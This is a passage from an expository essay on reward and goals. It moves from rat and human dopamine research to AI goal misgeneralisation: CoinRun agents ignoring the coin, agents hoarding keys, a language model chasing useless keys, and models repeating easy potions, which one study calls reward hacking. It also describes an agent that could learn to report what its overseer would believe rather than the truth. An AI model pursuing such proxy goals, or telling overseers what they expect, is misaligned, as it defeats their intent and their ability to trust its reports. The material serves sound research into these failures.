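An experimenter can test whether a rat presses a lever because of the food it brings by changing how much the rat values that food. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson did this in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind for free. The experimenters then made some rats sick after they ate the food they had worked for, and others sick after they ate the free food. In the final test, the rats could press the lever but received no food. Those that had developed an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

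This method, **outcome devaluation**, depends on withholding the food during the test. If pressing still delivered bad-tasting pellets, the rat could learn to stop by trial and error. Without pellets, it has to combine two things it already knows, that the lever brings this food and that the food is now disgusting. A robot that had stored only a preference for pressing couldn't do that. The free food also shows that the illness didn't put rats off pressing in general.

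Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the pellets were devalued, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as before. Dickinson and Bernard Balleine call the first group's behaviour goal-directed and the second group's a habit. Two rats can therefore press the same lever at the same rate and receive the same food, even though only one of them is pressing to get the food.

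Dopamine seems to contribute to the shift from goal-directed action to habit. In 2005 Alexis Faure and colleagues destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply the part of the rat striatum involved in habits. After training long enough to make lever pressing habitual in other rats, these rats still pressed less when the experimenters devalued the food. They could apparently pursue food as a goal but had difficulty forming the habit.

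The test does not settle every question about aim.

| Why the rat presses | What it does after its food becomes disgusting |
|---|---|
| From habit | Keeps pressing |
| For the food | Presses less |
| For the pleasure or dopamine it expects from the food | Presses less |

A hedonist can explain every devaluation result by saying the rat now expects less pleasure from the food. But the rat still has to represent which food each lever brings. If two levers earn different foods, a rat that has just eaten its fill of one will press more for the other. The content of the rat's goal therefore affects what it does, whether or not pleasure is its ultimate aim.

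### Wanting without liking

The hedonist's version of the argument assumes that how strongly a reward attracts an agent depends on the pleasure it gives. Kent Berridge and colleagues have spent decades separating the two. They measure **liking** by an animal's reactions to taste. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter things. They measure **wanting** by how strongly a reward or its cue attracts the animal, such as how fast the animal runs towards it.

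Berridge and Terry Robinson reported in 1998 that rats stop seeking food after losing nearly all their forebrain dopamine, but still lick their lips normally at a sweet taste. In 2003, Susana Peciña and colleagues studied mutant mice with about 70% more dopamine than usual between their neurons. These mice left the start of a runway sooner than ordinary mice, paused less and went more directly to a sweet reward at the end, but they showed no more signs of liking sugar when they tasted it.

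Other chemicals do change liking. When Peciña and Berridge injected an opioid drug into a spot of about one cubic millimetre in a rat's nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, the rat reacted more positively to sugar. Electric stimulation of the hypothalamus separates wanting from liking even more sharply. It can make a rat eat greedily, but Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found in 1991 that it didn't make the rat like the taste any better, and sometimes made it gape, a sign of disgust.

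These findings count against Morillo's view that the reward centre is the pleasure centre. They are less decisive about pleasure as an experience, because a rat whose forebrain has been disconnected still licks its lips at sugar, so such reactions may reflect an early judgment of the taste rather than a feeling. "Wanting" is also used here in a narrower sense than the everyday one. It means a pull towards a reward or its cue, which can occur without a plan or any belief about what the reward will be like.

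### Salt, shocks and wood

Pulls of this kind are also directed at specific things, as a 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Berridge showed. Each time a certain metal lever slid into a rat's cage, the experimenters squirted water as salty as the Dead Sea into its mouth. The rats hated the taste and learned to keep away from the lever. A different lever appeared before they got sugar, and they approached that one.

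The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it before getting any salt, even though that much salt had always tasted disgusting to them.

If the rats had stored only a bad score for the lever, they would have kept away until new experience improved it. They must have stored something about the salt. Jun Zhang, Berridge and colleagues had proposed a formula for such effects in 2009, in which the body's state, κ (kappa), changes a learned reward r as soon as the cue appears. For many appetites it could multiply the reward, so that hunger makes a food cue more attractive. But multiplying a bad score of −1 by 3 gives −3, which would drive the rat further away. For salt they needed an addition:

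current pull = r + log κ

With r = −1 and log κ = 3, the pull is +2, and the rat approaches.

Balleine found in 1992 that learned actions can be slower to change than attraction to cues. Rats trained to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing when they were full, unless they had earlier eaten that food while full and learned how little it appealed to them then. So an animal may be drawn at once to a cue for something its body needs, but need new experience before it changes what it works for. Testing only one of these would give a misleading picture of how flexible the animal's goals are.

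Berridge's laboratory has also made rats want a target that the experimenters chose. In 2014 Robinson, Shelley Warlow and Berridge gave rats two levers that earned identical sugar pellets. One lever also turned on light that excited neurons in the central amygdala, which interacts with the dopamine system. The rats soon pursued the pellets from that lever almost exclusively, and worked harder for them. They wouldn't work for the light alone, so the stimulation made them want a particular source of sugar without being a reward itself.

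In 2020 Warlow and colleagues excited the same amygdala neurons whenever a rat came near a rod that gave electric shocks. These rats repeatedly returned to touch the rod, shocking themselves each time, and also sought out cues associated with the shocks. Rats that received the stimulation with cocaine or sugar pursued that reward instead. In a different task, in which rats learned to fear a cue, the stimulation increased their fear, so it doesn't always produce attraction.

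In 1968, Valenstein and colleagues showed that a rat's response to stimulation of the hypothalamus can depend on what is nearby. They put food, water and a piece of wood in the cage, and a rat might respond to the current by eating. They then took the food away and kept switching the current on and off, and the rat began to drink or gnaw the wood. When they put the food back, the same current through the same electrode often produced both the new behaviour and the old one.

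These findings give some support to the second premise of the deflationary argument, that a signal can attach to almost anything, but they don't support its conclusion. A rat that wants sugar eats, while one that wants the rod keeps getting shocks, and the experimenters changed only what the rat encountered during the stimulation.

### A slow signal for nutrients

Outside the laboratory, an animal's body determines which things its reward signals attach to. Flavour is a difficult case because a mouse tastes food at once but digests it later. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022) found, in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, that some dopamine neurons in mice respond to nutrients in the gut, and others to the body's water balance tens of minutes after a thirsty mouse has drunk.

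In late 2026 James Grove, Zachary Knight and colleagues reported in *Nature* how mice learn about flavours from the nutrient signal. According to The Brighter Side of News' *UCSF study reveals how digestion helps the brain learn to love coffee*, they put a liquid meal straight into the stomach so that the mice couldn't taste it. Dopamine began to rise in the front part of the basolateral amygdala about 48 seconds after nutrients reached the stomach, and stayed high for about nine minutes after the infusion ended. This response is much slower than the bursts in Schultz's monkeys, which last a fraction of a second.

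The researchers then gave mice two flavoured drinks. Licking one caused glucose to flow into the stomach, and licking the other brought only water. Before training, about 35% of licks went to the flavour that would be paired with glucose. After six days, 81% did, in a test where licking either flavour sent nothing to the stomach. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons in the midbrain during training, the mice still drank but never developed the preference.

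Activating the dopamine fibres that lead to the amygdala made mice prefer a flavour that came with no calories. Brain scans of people also showed a response in the amygdala, which The Transmitter's *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* (2026) places on the left side, in the minute after eating.

Each answer to the question of what the mice were aiming for fits part of this experiment. The signal evolved to mark nutrients, and during training the researchers could replace the nutrients with the signal. In the end, the mice chose a flavour even when it brought neither nutrients nor the signal, much like the robot that goes to the doormat wherever it is. But the mice may well have expected nourishment from the flavour, and a devaluation test would be one way to find out.

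### Reinforcement or readiness to move

Another *Nature* paper from late 2026, by Allison Hamilos, John Assad and colleagues, makes nearly every stimulation experiment harder to interpret. Their mice had to wait after a starting signal before licking a spout, and got juice only if the first lick fell within a certain time window.

*A mechanism linking dopamine’s roles in reinforcement, movement and motivation*, an earlier version of the work, reports that a larger burst of dopamine made a mouse move earlier on its next attempt, and a smaller one made it move later. The successful time itself got no special reinforcement, whereas a standard policy-gradient update would make a mouse that got juice for licking at 4 seconds more likely to lick at 4 seconds again. Since juice brings a large burst and a premature lick doesn't, the mouse licks earlier after a success and later after a premature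 lick, which keeps it trying times around the rewarded window.

The effect followed artificial stimulation as well as natural bursts. *Мозг не записывает победу*, from the Russian outlet Pravda.ru, gives a secondhand figure of 88 milliseconds for the average shift after stimulation, and says there was no such shift in mice that lacked the light-sensitive channel. Another Russian report, AiF's *Ученые выяснили, как дофамин заставляет людей двигаться*, says the relationship held when the experimenters varied the size of the reward and how thirsty the mice were.

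If dopamine makes an animal readier to move, a rat that presses a lever faster during stimulation might not want anything more than before. A test that measures only how often or how soon an animal acts can't separate readiness from desire. Tests that offer a choice are less open to this objection. Extra readiness to move would presumably have increased responses to both of the macaque's pictures, and to both levers in the amygdala experiment, but the animals favoured one over the other.

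Recordings are even more ambiguous. Hamilos, Spedicato and colleagues (2021), in *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity*, found that dopamine signals in mice changed slowly before a self-timed lick and were related to its timing. Reviewers of a draft objected that the task made it difficult to tell whether the signals reflected the expectation of reward, a prediction error, the effort to hold back or the sense of time. All of these change as the lick approaches. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to make them change separately, as Takahashi did when he switched the flavour and kept the value the same.

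The effect of a dopamine burst may also depend on its timing relative to another brain chemical, acetylcholine. Technology Networks' *Dopamine's Dual Role Depends on Millisecond Timing* describes a 2026 study of rats that learned what different sounds meant about where and how much water they would get. Dopamine predicted what the rats learned when it coincided with a dip in acetylcholine, and how vigorously they moved next when it coincided with a burst of acetylcholine. The timing of the two cases often differed by tens of milliseconds. Triggering dopamine with a flash of light may disturb its timing relative to acetylcholine, so the same flash could cause a rat to learn, move more vigorously, or do some of both.

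## Evidence from patients and volunteers

A few patients with electrodes in their brains have pressed buttons much as rats press levers. Because the patients could talk, their doctors could ask them what it felt like and why they kept going.

### Patients who stimulated their own brains

In 1950 the psychiatrist Robert Heath began implanting electrodes in patients at Tulane University, and later he let some of them switch on the current themselves. A passage by the physiologist José Delgado in HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator and a counter for seventeen weeks. The man pressed most often for current in the septal region, an area deep in the front of the brain. He said this made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. The current also relieved his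 narcolepsy, which gave him another reason to press.

In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath described two patients and concluded that people will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One patient kept pressing a button that seemed to bring him close to recalling a memory, although he was frustrated that he could never quite recall it. Someone who had only counted his presses might have concluded that he enjoyed the current, when he was trying to retrieve the memory.

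Heath's best-known patient was a 24-year-old man called B-19. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, he once stimulated his septal region 1,200 times in three hours. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and protested whenever the staff took the device away. In BBC's *The science of addiction*, Kent Berridge emphasises the arousal. *The Neuroscience of Pleasure*, a summary of research, adds that transcripts from electrode patients mostly suggest wanting without liking, as in Berridge's rats.

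Heath's reports are poor evidence. B-19 had epilepsy, depression and a history of drug use. He was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, and Heath was trying to make him heterosexual. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*, discuss another Tulane patient, whom the researchers called "clearly nonnormal" and who, as far as their article shows, never consented. Patients in such positions may tell a doctor what he hopes to hear. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without controls and reading what he wanted into the data. Such criticism came late, and Baumeister (2000), in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, notes that almost all accounts of the work were admiring for nearly twenty years.

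A later case is better documented. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode implanted for chronic pain in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. She soon discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case description. At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and tampered with the device to get a stronger current. She continued even though high settings disturbed her heart rhythm. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back.

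The woman evidently still wanted something else at least some of the time, unlike the parcel robot at its counter. Ainslie would probably call the stimulation a hijacker, because she preferred it only while the urge lasted.

The electrode also did more than deliver a reward signal. During stimulation, Portenoy and colleagues found weakness and loss of sensation on the patient's left side, worse verbal abilities, better spatial ones, changes in several hormones and higher energy use across both halves of the brain. We can't tell which of these effects she was seeking. Doctors write case reports about unusual patients, so a handful of reports can't show how often people with electrodes behave like this.

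Still, these cases show that a person can pursue stimulation even when it does great harm to the rest of her life, not that she had been pursuing it all along. Before the operation, the woman had cared for her family even though doing so brought her no electrical stimulation.

### Dopamine drugs and Parkinson's disease

Drugs that act on the dopamine system provide evidence from many more people. Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, and to help them move, some patients take **dopamine agonists**, which activate dopamine receptors in dopamine's place. Some of these patients develop impulse-control disorders: they begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

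The largest early study, DOMINION, covered 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the researchers interviewed patients selected at random from scheduled clinic visits, and a drug manufacturer supported the study. The table gives the rates that Daniel Weintraub and colleagues first presented at a conference, as reported by MDedge.

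| Disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |

In the full paper, published in 2010, the overall rate was similar for the two main agonists, at 17.7% for pramipexole and 15.5% for ropinirole. A later Hong Kong study, *Impulse control and related behavioral disorders (ICRD) in Idiopathic Parkinson’s Disease*, likewise reported no known compelling evidence that one agonist is riskier than another. In the 2010 paper, 13.6% of all the patients had at least one of the disorders, but only 3.9% had two or more. So most affected patients lost control of only one of the things they enjoyed.

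Nobody assigned the drugs at random, and doctors may prescribe agonists to patients who were already more at risk, such as younger ones. But other findings make it likely that the drugs are partly responsible. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found these disorders in 15.4% of 253 patients in Luxembourg who took agonists and 6.9% of 217 who didn't. Among 156 patients they followed for two years, the disorders became more common in those on agonists. In a Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, the risk rose with the dose. Beccuti, Guaraldi and colleagues (2020), in *Increased prevalence of impulse control disorder symptoms in endocrine diseases*, also found more symptoms in people who took agonists for hormonal conditions rather than Parkinson's disease.

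The absolute rates depend heavily on how researchers count cases. *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients* (Wang, Wei and Xiao, 2016) found disorders in 4.15% of 217 patients in Shanghai, counting only cases that a specialist had confirmed. *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* used a screening questionnaire and found symptoms in 46.6% of 90 patients in southern Brazil. Because the studies differ in both method and place, comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies.

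One possible mechanism is that agonists weaken the effect of the dopamine dips that normally follow disappointments, because they keep activating receptors while the dopamine neurons pause. Consistent with this, Michael Frank and colleagues found in 2004 that Parkinson's patients who had taken their dopamine medication were better at learning which symbols usually won than which usually lost, while patients who had skipped it showed the reverse.

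A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a bet wins £10 with probability 0.4 and loses £10 with probability 0.6, so that it costs £2 on average. A gambler's estimate V of the bet's value stops changing when the upward and downward corrections balance:

0.4 × (10 − V) = 0.6 × (V + 10), so V = −2

If a drug halves the effect of every negative error, the balance moves:

0.4 × (10 − V) = 0.5 × 0.6 × (V + 10), so V ≈ +1.4

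On the drug, the gambler overvalues a losing bet, although the bet itself has not changed. The drug would not change his estimate of something that always turned out as expected. This mechanism would therefore explain gambling better than binge eating, since familiar food is rarely worse than expected. A stronger pull towards food may explain binge eating better.

A European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, covered a wider range of behaviours, and about 45% of respondents reported at least one.

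| Behaviour | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Binge eating | 23.2% |
| Compulsive shopping | 15.1% |
| Excessive devotion to a hobby | 14.7% |
| Hypersexuality | 11.7% |
| Compulsive use of Parkinson's medication | 9.4% |
| Pathological gambling | 4.2% |

All six behaviours were more common among people taking agonists than among people who had never taken them. Compulsive use of medication comes closest to pursuing the signal itself, because the medication acts on the dopamine system directly. Yet many more patients overate or shopped compulsively than overused their medication, even though they had the pills at home. If people only ever wanted the signal, we might expect compulsive medication use to be the most common problem. This evidence is only suggestive, because a swallowed pill works slowly and many patients may not connect it with how they feel.

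As in the amygdala experiments on rats, a single kind of change to the signal can strengthen very different pursuits. Which pursuit it strengthens seems to depend partly on the person, since the Spanish patients with these disorders were more likely to have had similar problems before. The choice of pursuit also matters a great deal to patients and their families, because a man who gambles every night may lose the family's house, while one who works on his model railway every night may just annoy his wife.

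### Reward without a scorekeeper

In the cases so far, something from outside altered the signal. Ordinarily a person's own brain has to produce it, and Juechems and Summerfield argue in *Where does value come from?* that this makes the usual picture of reinforcement learning odd. An artificial player gets its score from the video game, but nothing in nature gives an animal a score. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace reach the brain as sensations like any others, and the brain has to work out what they are worth. They call this the **reward paradox**.

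Evolution has largely built in the values of sugar and pain. But a hamburger is worth less to someone who has just eaten, is nervous about an exam or is a committed vegetarian, and evolution can hardly have built in a separate value for each case.

Juechems and Summerfield's answer builds on an older theory of hunger and thirst. An animal keeps track of its present state and of a desired state, or **setpoint**, and reward is how much closer an event brings it:

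reward = distance from the setpoint before − distance after

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its distance from the setpoint is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

| Short of food, water | What it gets | New distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 1 unit of water | √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24 | +0.76 |
| 3, 4 | 1 unit of food | √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.47 | +0.53 |
| 3, 0 | 1 unit of water | √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16 | −0.16 |

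A sip of water can be better than food or worse than nothing to an animal, depending on how thirsty it is. This is often hard to see in laboratory experiments, because researchers usually make the animal thirsty, offer it only liquid and stop when it no longer wants to work. During the experiment, the amount of liquid therefore looks just like a score given from outside the animal.

Juechems and Summerfield propose that people also acquire setpoints for things like financial security, moral worth and professional status. On this view the goal comes first, and an event is rewarding because it brings the goal closer. The proposal explains less about why someone acquires one setpoint rather than another, so part of the puzzle shifts to that question. A person could also cheat by closing the gap in another way, lowering her standards or persuading herself that she has already met them, which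 would be the equivalent of a robot working its counter by hand.

O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) hypothesise in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* that people weigh costs and benefits carefully when choosing a goal, but that once they have chosen, every step towards it releases dopamine. This would explain how someone can spend an evening playing solitaire even though she would never have ranked it among her priorities. Much of their case begins with everyday observations like this one, so it needed testing. The 2026 finding that dopamine in mice rises as they move towards a goal fits their hypothesis.

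### Turning a picture into a reward

If goals determine what is rewarding, an experimenter should be able to create a new reward by giving someone a new goal. Samuel McDougle, Anne Collins and colleagues tried this in 2022. In one condition, volunteers learned which options to choose by earning points. In another, the feedback was an abstract image they had never seen before. The experimenters told them which image to aim for, and a different image meant failure.

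The volunteers learned from the images as they did from points. Brain scans showed reward-like responses to the goal images in circuits associated with dopamine, and activity in prefrontal areas involved in deliberate control seemed to help give the images their value. The scans measure blood flow rather than dopamine, so they can't show that dopamine neurons fired. But the goal image had no history of leading to food, money or praise, so past reward can't explain why it worked as a reward and the other image didn't.

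Gaia Molinaro and Collins argue more broadly in *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (2023) that a goal affects all the ingredients of reinforcement learning, namely which features of a situation a person notices, which actions she considers and which outcomes count as rewards. For example, someone looking for a blue pen on a messy desk learns little about where the scissors are.

This flexibility takes effort, since a person has to remember what she is looking for while also learning how to get it. In six experiments reported in 2025, Molinaro and Collins found that people learned less well when more outcomes could count as goals, and better when a simple rule covered the goals. A rule like "anything striped" is easier to remember than twelve separate pictures. Molinaro and Collins think that people first hold the goal in working memory and then, with practice, compress it into such a rule,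 which they can apply automatically. As this account predicts, people who processed the feedback faster tended to learn better, though this correlation could also mean that quick people are better at both.

A compressed rule can also fail to match the goal it summarises. A waiter who wants his customers to enjoy their evening may start to judge each night by his tips and then be pleased by a large tip from a customer who had a miserable time.

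### Which comes first?

A defender of the deflationary argument could reply that the volunteers wanted the image only because they wanted to do well, and that they wanted to do well because parents and teachers had rewarded them for it. This may be true, and it would explain why they cooperated with the experimenter. But to explain why one image became rewarding and the other didn't, we need the goal they had at the time. A person's goals can determine what she finds rewarding at a given moment, even if years of reward shaped those goals.

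Goals don't control every reward, though. The patients' electrodes worked whether or not the current served any goal they already had, and the woman with the thalamic electrode couldn't stop finding the stimulation appealing just by deciding that she wanted her old life back. A goal can determine how rewarding an event is only if the brain evaluates the event against that goal, and an electrode or a drug can bypass some of that evaluation. In the deflationary argument, cases like these are the model for all motivation, but they are unusual because the evaluation is missing or distorted.

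### Games people invent

The volunteers in McDougle's study got their goals from an experimenter. In *Goals as reward-producing programs* (2025), Guy Davidson, Brenden Lake and colleagues studied goals that people made up themselves. They showed people a virtual room containing toys, balls and furniture, asked them to invent games that one person could play and score there, and collected nearly a hundred games.

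They then translated each game into a short computer program that scores a record of what a player did. One program might award a point each time a ball goes from the player's hand into the bin without touching the floor. Another might award points only if the player builds a tower before knocking it down. Because these programs can use the history of play, they can express goals that a reward without memory can't, such as keeping to the same side on both roads.

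The researchers also built a model that writes new programs. Human judges couldn't distinguish its games from human ones when the model's games combined elements much as people had. Any program that returns a number is a possible reward function, so there are infinitely many, but people seem to invent goals from a small and recognisable part of that range. So people don't treat all goals as interchangeable, even when a goal is optional and little depends on it. The method suits goals with clear scoring rules, and a goal such as being a good friend would be much harder to write as a program.

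### Six potions

It also matters which goal someone chooses from a fixed list. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five language models in a potion-brewing game. On each turn, the player chose one of six potions, then tried a sequence of two or four ingredients. A correct sequence filled the flask and a wrong one left it empty. After 144 turns, players took a surprise test on all six recipes. People got no extra pay or course credit for learning the recipes.

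People generally learned several recipes over time and tended to rehearse them in turn, whereas a player who wanted only to see full flasks would have learned one and repeated it. They succeeded on only 40% of turns during the learning phase, but scored 64% on the test of potions they had practised. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during learning but did worse on the test, because they kept returning to solutions they already knew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout, though it did much better when the same task was about acrobatic moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice of goals was the most similar to people's, and it almost always passed the test. In general, runs of the same model differed from each other much less than people did.

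Molinaro and colleagues describe the repetition as a sign of reward hacking. That seems too strong, since the players were free to choose any potion and weren't told about the test. A model that brewed the same potion a hundred times had found an easy way to achieve its chosen goal. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and asking it to reason step by step narrowed the gap between its learning and test scores. They caution that newer models may behave differently.

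Players who kept choosing the same potion were worse prepared when someone asked them for a different one, even though a full flask meant the same thing whichever potion was in it. The choice of goal therefore mattered even in a game that is nearly an ideal case for treating goals as interchangeable.

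## Experiments where the reward stays the same and the learned goal differs

Unlike the players in the potion game, an artificial agent in training usually doesn't choose its own goal. The question of determination is whether the reward alone settles which goal it ends up with. The most direct test is to keep the reward the same, change something else about the training, and put the trained agents in a new situation. If they then pursue different things, something besides the reward must have caused the difference.

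This test avoids a difficulty with the animal experiments, where a hedonist could always reply that the rat was after pleasure. Even if every agent wants its reward, that desire can't explain a difference between two agents with the same rewards. Engineers can also start with two exact copies of a network, which is impossible with rats.

More accurate rewards wouldn't remove the ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who trains an agent to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and every label she gives is right. The agent could learn to report whether the code is correct or to report what the engineer would say about it. Both policies score perfectly in training, and they give different answers only when a piece of code would fool her.

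In these experiments, an agent may do badly in a new situation because it lacks the necessary skill, so failure alone doesn't show that it learned a different goal. Two runs of the same training can also turn out differently by chance, so experimenters need several runs of each training setup.

Many experiments on language models also keep something other than the reward fixed, in this case the set of training examples. They use **supervised fine-tuning**, in which a trainer shows the model example answers and makes those answers more probable, without scoring anything.

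### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. Its best-known agents played CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. The levels varied a good deal, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

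The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward function had rewarded exactly what the researchers wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this example to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from misspecification, in which a developer gives a model a goal that only roughly matches the intended one.

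Counting coins alone would have hidden the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, presumably because the coin is often on the way to the end. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent ran past the coin and then jumped up and down at the far end indefinitely.

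When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it in the test. The reward function was the same for all these agents, so it can't explain why some learned to go for the coin and others learned to run right. The rewards they received differed slightly, though, because an agent that ran past the coin in one of those few levels got nothing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found a milder way to fix it. When the coin appeared anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, the agents later found coins anywhere in the level.

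The remedy worked less well in a maze, where an agent drawn as a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. It later went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. The researchers tried varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. To their surprise, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer reliably led to the cheese.

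Running right might be only a habit, like that of the robot that learned to walk forty paces and open its gripper. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal and if it were following a fixed rule without one:

P(goal | path) = p(path | goal) ÷ [p(path | goal) + p(path | no goal)]

In a test on a small grid, the calculation assigned a 0.9999 probability of pursuing a goal to a policy that walked to where the target used to be. It assigned 0.07 to a policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the case that CoinRun agents pursue a goal rests on how well they cope with levels they have never played.

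Even within one CoinRun agent, the same reward produced different goals. The training method uses a policy, called the actor, and a separate network, called the critic, that estimates the value of each situation. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In a further test with a permeable end wall, the critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there. In all 114 episodes where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The actor had come to favour moving right, while the critic favoured the end wall, although both had learned from the same coins.

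### Too many keys

In the coin and cheese tasks, the intended goal and the learned one matched perfectly during training. Langosco and colleagues also tried a task where they matched only roughly. An agent moves through a maze of keys and chests and gets a reward each time it opens a chest, which uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

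In the test, the agents routinely went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent got distracted by the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed which keys it was carrying, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why the training mazes couldn't correct this. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that also likes keys for their own sake still opens chests, only slightly later than it should. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours for 7 keys it can't use. If each detour takes ten extra moves and the discount factor is 0.99, the remaining chests are delayed by 70 moves and each is worth only 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49 as much. The same preference then reduces the agent's reward by about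 half.

Temporal-difference learning offers a natural explanation for why the agent likes keys. When keys are scarce, picking one up raises the total reward the agent can expect, so the pickup itself produces a positive prediction error. Langosco and colleagues add that a stand-in goal is often easier to learn because it comes up more frequently than the real one.

Language models can show a weak attraction to keys without any training on the task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B by giving it a text map of a grid and asking it to reach a goal square one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed and the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its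 wasted moves went towards it. Another grid had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them, and the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of attempts on this grid, compared with 75.5% without the key.

The researchers only gave the model instructions, so this experiment doesn't hold the reward fixed. They suspect the model's attraction to keys comes from its earlier training, since keys usually mean progress in games. If so, an agent may start learning a new task with some goals already partly formed.

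But a wrong move doesn't always indicate a wrong goal. In other grids without keys, Arghal and colleagues trained small networks to reconstruct the model's picture of the map from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. The reconstructions were far from perfect, but they suggest many of the model's mistakes came from misjudging where things were.

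### What the agent learned first

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of earlier training directly. Their agents looked for coloured shapes in small mazes, receiving +1 for reaching the right object and −0.1 for every other move. Twelve agents trained on a single object, such as a red cross. Another 96 trained on one object for 3 million steps and then on a second for 3 million more. Brown and Young then had all 108 agents choose between two objects, using 276 different pairs.

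Brown and Young ranked the objects for each agent, and the ranking correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects, even though they had never had to choose before and no reward had ever depended on such a choice.

These preferences usually followed shape more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found a preference for colour instead. They trained a mouse to reach a yellow line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although the reward was equally compatible with seeking yellow things and seeking lines. The feature an agent learns to seek probably depends on the network and on how conspicuous the particular shapes and colours are. In Brown and Young's mazes, crosses had the strongest effect and the colour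 black the weakest.

Values from the first stage also persisted through the second, even for features that the second object lacked. Two agents could therefore have identical rewards and tasks throughout the second stage and still have different goals afterwards.

A feature that appeared in both stages gained extra value and held back the other feature of the second object. This closely resembles blocking in rats. A simplified version of Brown and Young's model shows how it happens. Suppose an agent's liking for a red cross is the sum of a value for red and a value for crosses, and its chance of reaching one is

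P = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−(red + cross))]

Training raises both values in proportion to P(1 − P). The table compares an agent that is new to both features with one that has already learned to look for red rings.

| | Value of red | Value of cross | P | P(1 − P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New to both | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Already looks for red rings | 4 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.018 |

The second agent already reaches nearly every red cross because of the cross's color, so it has little left to improve. At first, its value for crosses grows about 14 times more slowly than the other agent's.

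The order of training can therefore also matter. Brown and Young found that when two objects shared a feature, swapping the two training stages could substantially change an agent's final preferences, even though it practised the same two tasks for just as long.

### The same cheeses for different reasons

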